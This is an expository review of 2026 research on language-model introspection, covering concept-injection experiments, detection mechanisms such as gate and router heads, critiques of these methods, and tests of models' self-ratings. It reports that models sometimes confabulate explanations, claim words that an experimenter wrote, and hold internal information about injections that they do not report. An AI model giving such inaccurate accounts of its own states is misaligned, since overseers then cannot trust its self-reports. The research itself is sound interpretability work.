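Most trials failed, usually because the model said that it detected nothing. Sometimes the injected concept still appeared in its denial. After Lindsey injected "ocean", the model reported no injected thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Stronger injections could make it ramble about the concept or claim to see it, as when it described a speck of dust after an injection of "dust".

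An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no, and it didn't say yes more often. The model might also say yes because that let it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. In another version, Lindsey therefore invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

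### Four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: the description is correct.
- *Grounding*: the description causally depends on the state it describes.
- *Internality*: the state influences the description inside the model, and not through text that the model has already written and could read back.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers that it is in the state, and doesn't merely turn the state into words.

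A model that describes itself as a neural network is accurate, but it may give that description only because its developers trained it to. The injection experiment is good evidence of grounding because the text was the same with and without the injection. The rule about mentioning the word too early addresses internality.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while pushing its activations towards the word "love". The model might begin "I am thinking about", and the push would then make "love" the likely next word. Its answer would be true and would depend on the injected state, but the model need not have registered anything about itself. Lindsey therefore asked whether there was an injected thought. The bread vector obviously makes a model more likely to say "bread", but there is no obvious reason it should make "yes" more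 likely. He regards the "yes" answers as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation, but did not find the representation itself.

The yes-or-no question also helps with the pill problem. An injection might cause a model to say something true about its state without the state causing the report. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett, who worked on the Macbeth experiment, call this *causal bypassing*. They think detection is the best existing test against it, because the bread vector is not directly connected to the idea of an injection.

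### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey also looked for a case in which models use information about their earlier states without being asked to introspect. He showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote the model's answer himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, models usually said it had been an accident.

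When Lindsey injected the bread vector while Opus 4.1 was processing the sentence, the model became more likely to claim it had meant to say "bread". Injecting the vector after the answer did not have a similar effect. The model therefore based its judgement of whether the word was its own partly on its state before the word appeared.

This closely resembles Wegner and Wheatley's experiment, in which hearing "swan" made people feel more responsible for a stop that someone else had forced. Opus 4.1 was more likely to claim a word as its own if its activations had already contained the concept. Its claim was grounded in that earlier state, but it was also unfaithful because Lindsey had written the word.

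The model also made up reasons why bread had come to mind, although in one case it later withdrew the reason. A single reply can therefore contain both a grounded report of a state and a confabulated explanation of it.

In Nisbett and Wilson's terms, a model reports a mental content when it names an injected word and a process when it explains its answer. A model could name every injected word and still say that it carries the 1 when it adds 36 and 59. To test that explanation, researchers would have to change how the model adds and see whether the explanation changed to match.

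### When "no" doesn't mean no

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for the same ability in a much smaller model, the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking whether there had been an injection. They fixed the wording of the first part so that the model's own earlier replies couldn't contain a clue. They measured the probability that the model gave to "yes" as the next word, rather than collecting answers.

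At first, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

The model also contained information that its answers didn't convey. The researchers used the *logit lens*, which turns the activations of a middle layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" rose to nearly 100% at around layer 60 of 64, before the last few layers lowered it.

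However, the wording of the question mattered in ways that are hard to explain. When the researchers asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the model did best with meaningless filler text in place of the document. Its accuracy was then 84%, counting trials with and without an injection equally, so that guessing would score 50%. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9% when it was given the document that had helped Qwen.

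The vague question is also easier in one respect, because the injection might lead a model to say that bread seems salient simply by making bread salient. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this and don't claim to have shown that the model monitors its own states.

Training may explain some of the false denials. Developers teach models to refuse certain requests, and models may also learn to deny having thoughts in the process. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the pattern of activity that produces refusals in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model then detected 63.8% of injections, up from 10.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

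Training also seems to create the ability. Before Google trained Gemma as an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, gained the ability when developers trained it on pairs of answers with one marked as better, but not when they only gave it good answers to imitate. The subject of the pairs made little difference.

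Skinner thought that people learn to describe private events because other people reward them for doing so. OLMo presumably learned the relevant words from human writing, but nobody had to reward it for reporting injections correctly.

### Gates and routers

Macar and colleagues also traced how Gemma detects an injection. Some of its features, which they call *gates*, normally push it towards answering no. An injection activates many earlier-layer features, which they call *evidence carriers*, and these suppress the gates. When they injected a concept but held the gates at their usual levels, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depended on largely separate parts of the model, in later layers.

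Like the study of addition, this one relied on a separately trained approximation of parts of the model. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) worked directly with the model's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. The researchers marked ten words in a text, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model where the concept had been injected. The model had to answer with a word's label or "none", and they scored the first thing it wrote.

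Three small models named the right position on 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers had chosen concepts that the models were good at locating, so these figures don't apply to concepts in general. When no concept was injected, the models answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time and gave false alarms the rest of the time.

Zou and colleagues found that 32 *gate heads* in each model affect whether it reports a position, while one or two *router heads* in a later layer help select the position. To separate these effects, they ran the models on a text without an injection, but copied in the gate heads' output from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' output from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word on 3% to 5%.

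The researchers also reset the gate heads during an injection. The models then answered "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried the position. Like Qwen in the earlier experiment, they had information about the injection that they didn't report.

These results greatly strengthen the case for grounding. Lindsey showed that an injection changes a model's answer, and the later studies identify parts of the model through which it does so. But the router heads select *where* the change occurred, so they don't explain how a model could identify the injected concept as bread.

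### Models love apples

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can sometimes detect an injected concept but mostly can't identify it. They injected 821 concepts into two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When the injection was at the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an injected thought 53.9% of the time, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Neither model reported an injected thought when there was none, though the researchers ran only 30 such trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama.

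Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those answers were "apple". Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", though Llama gave it less often. Both models' wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, we would expect their wrong answers to be related to it, such as "cake" for bread.

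The right answers may not come from introspection either. An injection that continues during the reply pushes the model towards the injected word, so it may eventually say "bread" for that reason alone. Qwen's correct answers did tend to come later in its replies than its wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen still detected it almost as often, but mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in the later layers.

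Lindsey had similarly noticed that when he subtracted a concept vector in Opus 4.1 instead of adding it, the model detected the change about as well, but the words it named followed no obvious pattern.

Zou and colleagues cite *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, as describing which internal representations models can put into words. But a model can express a concept without recognising that anything has happened to it, as Opus 4.1 did with its calm ocean, so putting a representation into words is not enough for a model to report it as its own state.

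Lederman and Mahowald also cast doubt on some of the "yes" answers. At many layers, injections made Qwen answer yes as often when asked whether another model had received an injected thought as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better layers, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

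Lindsey's unrelated questions could have missed this kind of bias, because they didn't resemble the question about injections. But at the better layers, Qwen said yes most often to the question about itself, so Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that models seem able to introspect. They compare the models to Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, because the models detect that something has happened and then make up what it was.

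### Injected, or just unusual?

Singh and colleagues question what the models detect. In Lindsey's experiment, a model's state was unusual on exactly those trials when he had injected something, so a model that noticed only that its state was unusual would have done just as well. They added a third kind of trial, in which the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody touched its activations:

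| Trial | Is the model's state unusual? | Did anyone inject something? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | No | No |
| Ordinary prompt with an injection | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt that pushes the model towards a concept | Perhaps | No |

Four open-weight models often reported an injection on the third kind of trial, even when instructed to distinguish these trials from the second kind. This suggests that they were detecting something unusual and accepting the experimenter's suggestion about its cause. Similarly, a woman with a fever can tell that she is ill, but she may blame food poisoning if her doctor has just mentioned it.

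Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection, provided that the report depends on the internal change and doesn't merely translate it into words. They also put the concept word into the text instead of injecting the concept, and the models were then poor at locating it. This is some evidence that the models respond differently to odd text and odd activations, although a single out-of-place word is a much weaker manipulation than a prompt written to push a model towards a concept.

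Singh and colleagues accept that injection tests for privileged access, since an observer who sees only the text can't know about the injection. They think some other experiments don't test for it. In one, Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences about right and wrong actions into two groups according to a model's activations, and the model learned from examples to predict each sentence's group. But Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict the group at least as well from the words alone, using the numbers that represent them before the model's first layer. An observer who saw only the text could therefore have predicted it too.

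They also require *second-order computation*, which means a model must represent something about its own representations. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded a certain size might be very reliable, but nobody would say that it was monitoring its own thoughts. Accurate reports can't rule out such a mechanism, so researchers also have to look inside the model. Singh and colleagues describe the work of Macar and colleagues as a first step.

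The mechanism in Gemma is more complicated than a size limit, because it combines weak evidence from very many features. It is less clear whether the mechanism represents the model's state or only responds to it. Skinner would have required only a response. In his account, a child can report a toothache once the ache controls the words, without a further inner state that represents the ache. By that standard, and by the definition of a grounded report, detecting an injection is enough to count as reporting an internal state. Singh and colleagues have a good case only against the stronger claim that models observe their own thoughts.

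*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviewed a year of these experiments and repeated several on a wide range of models. Shiller called the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. The models most likely to be able to introspect belong to the leading companies, and outsiders can't inject anything into them. Shiller therefore thinks it is up to researchers inside those companies to show that their models are different.

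### Happiness from 0 to 9

Developers also ask models to rate their own states, including in assessments of the models' welfare. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether such ratings measure anything. They had eight open-weight models hold 100 conversations each. After every reply, they asked the model, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9, then deleted the question so that it couldn't affect the rest of the conversation.

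They built *probes* whose readings they could compare with the ratings. They told a model to act happy and then to act sad, and found the direction in its activations that best separated the two. This probe measures how closely the model's activity resembles its activity when it acts happy, whether or not it feels anything. They built similar probes for interest, focus and impulsiveness.

The models' happiness ratings tended to rise over a conversation while the probe readings fell. Even in the cases where the ratings were clearly related to probe readings taken before the question, those readings explained an average of only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. Readings taken after the question, just before the model answered, explained 13.6%.

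Asking the question seems to have changed what the probes measured. It typically shifted their readings by about three standard deviations from those at the start of the model's next ordinary reply, and a question about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as much. The neighbour who kept asking the woman about her umbrella had the same problem. Part of the shift may come from the probes, though, because they might misread the activity of any model that is about to write a single digit.

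The ratings do depend on these states to some extent. When the researchers pushed a model's activations along one of the probes, its rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was more closely related to the probe for the state it named than to the other three probes in only nine combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rating of happiness followed the probe for interest much more closely than the probe for happiness. A rating can therefore depend on a state other than the one it names. Larger models did no better, though the largest had only 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

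A model's confidence ratings can also reflect something other than its accuracy. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions like those in the training, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. On other subjects, it tracked how consistently they chose the same answer, so a model that reliably gave the same wrong answer would be confident about it.

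None of these experiments can show whether a model experiences anything. When Lindsey injected "poetry" into Opus 4.1, it detected the injection and compared it to "a gentle intrusion or a whisper". He could verify the injection and its subject, but not that it was like a whisper. He suspects that models make such details up, and they could draw on the many descriptions in their training text of thoughts that arrive uninvited.

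Lindsey suggests that his results might count as evidence of *access consciousness*, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report. He says they don't bear directly on *phenomenal consciousness*, which is experience itself. As with experiments on people, an epiphenomenalist would expect the same results with or without experience. A physicalist would still have to ask whether this kind of activity amounts to an experience, and changing the activity to see what the model writes doesn't answer that.
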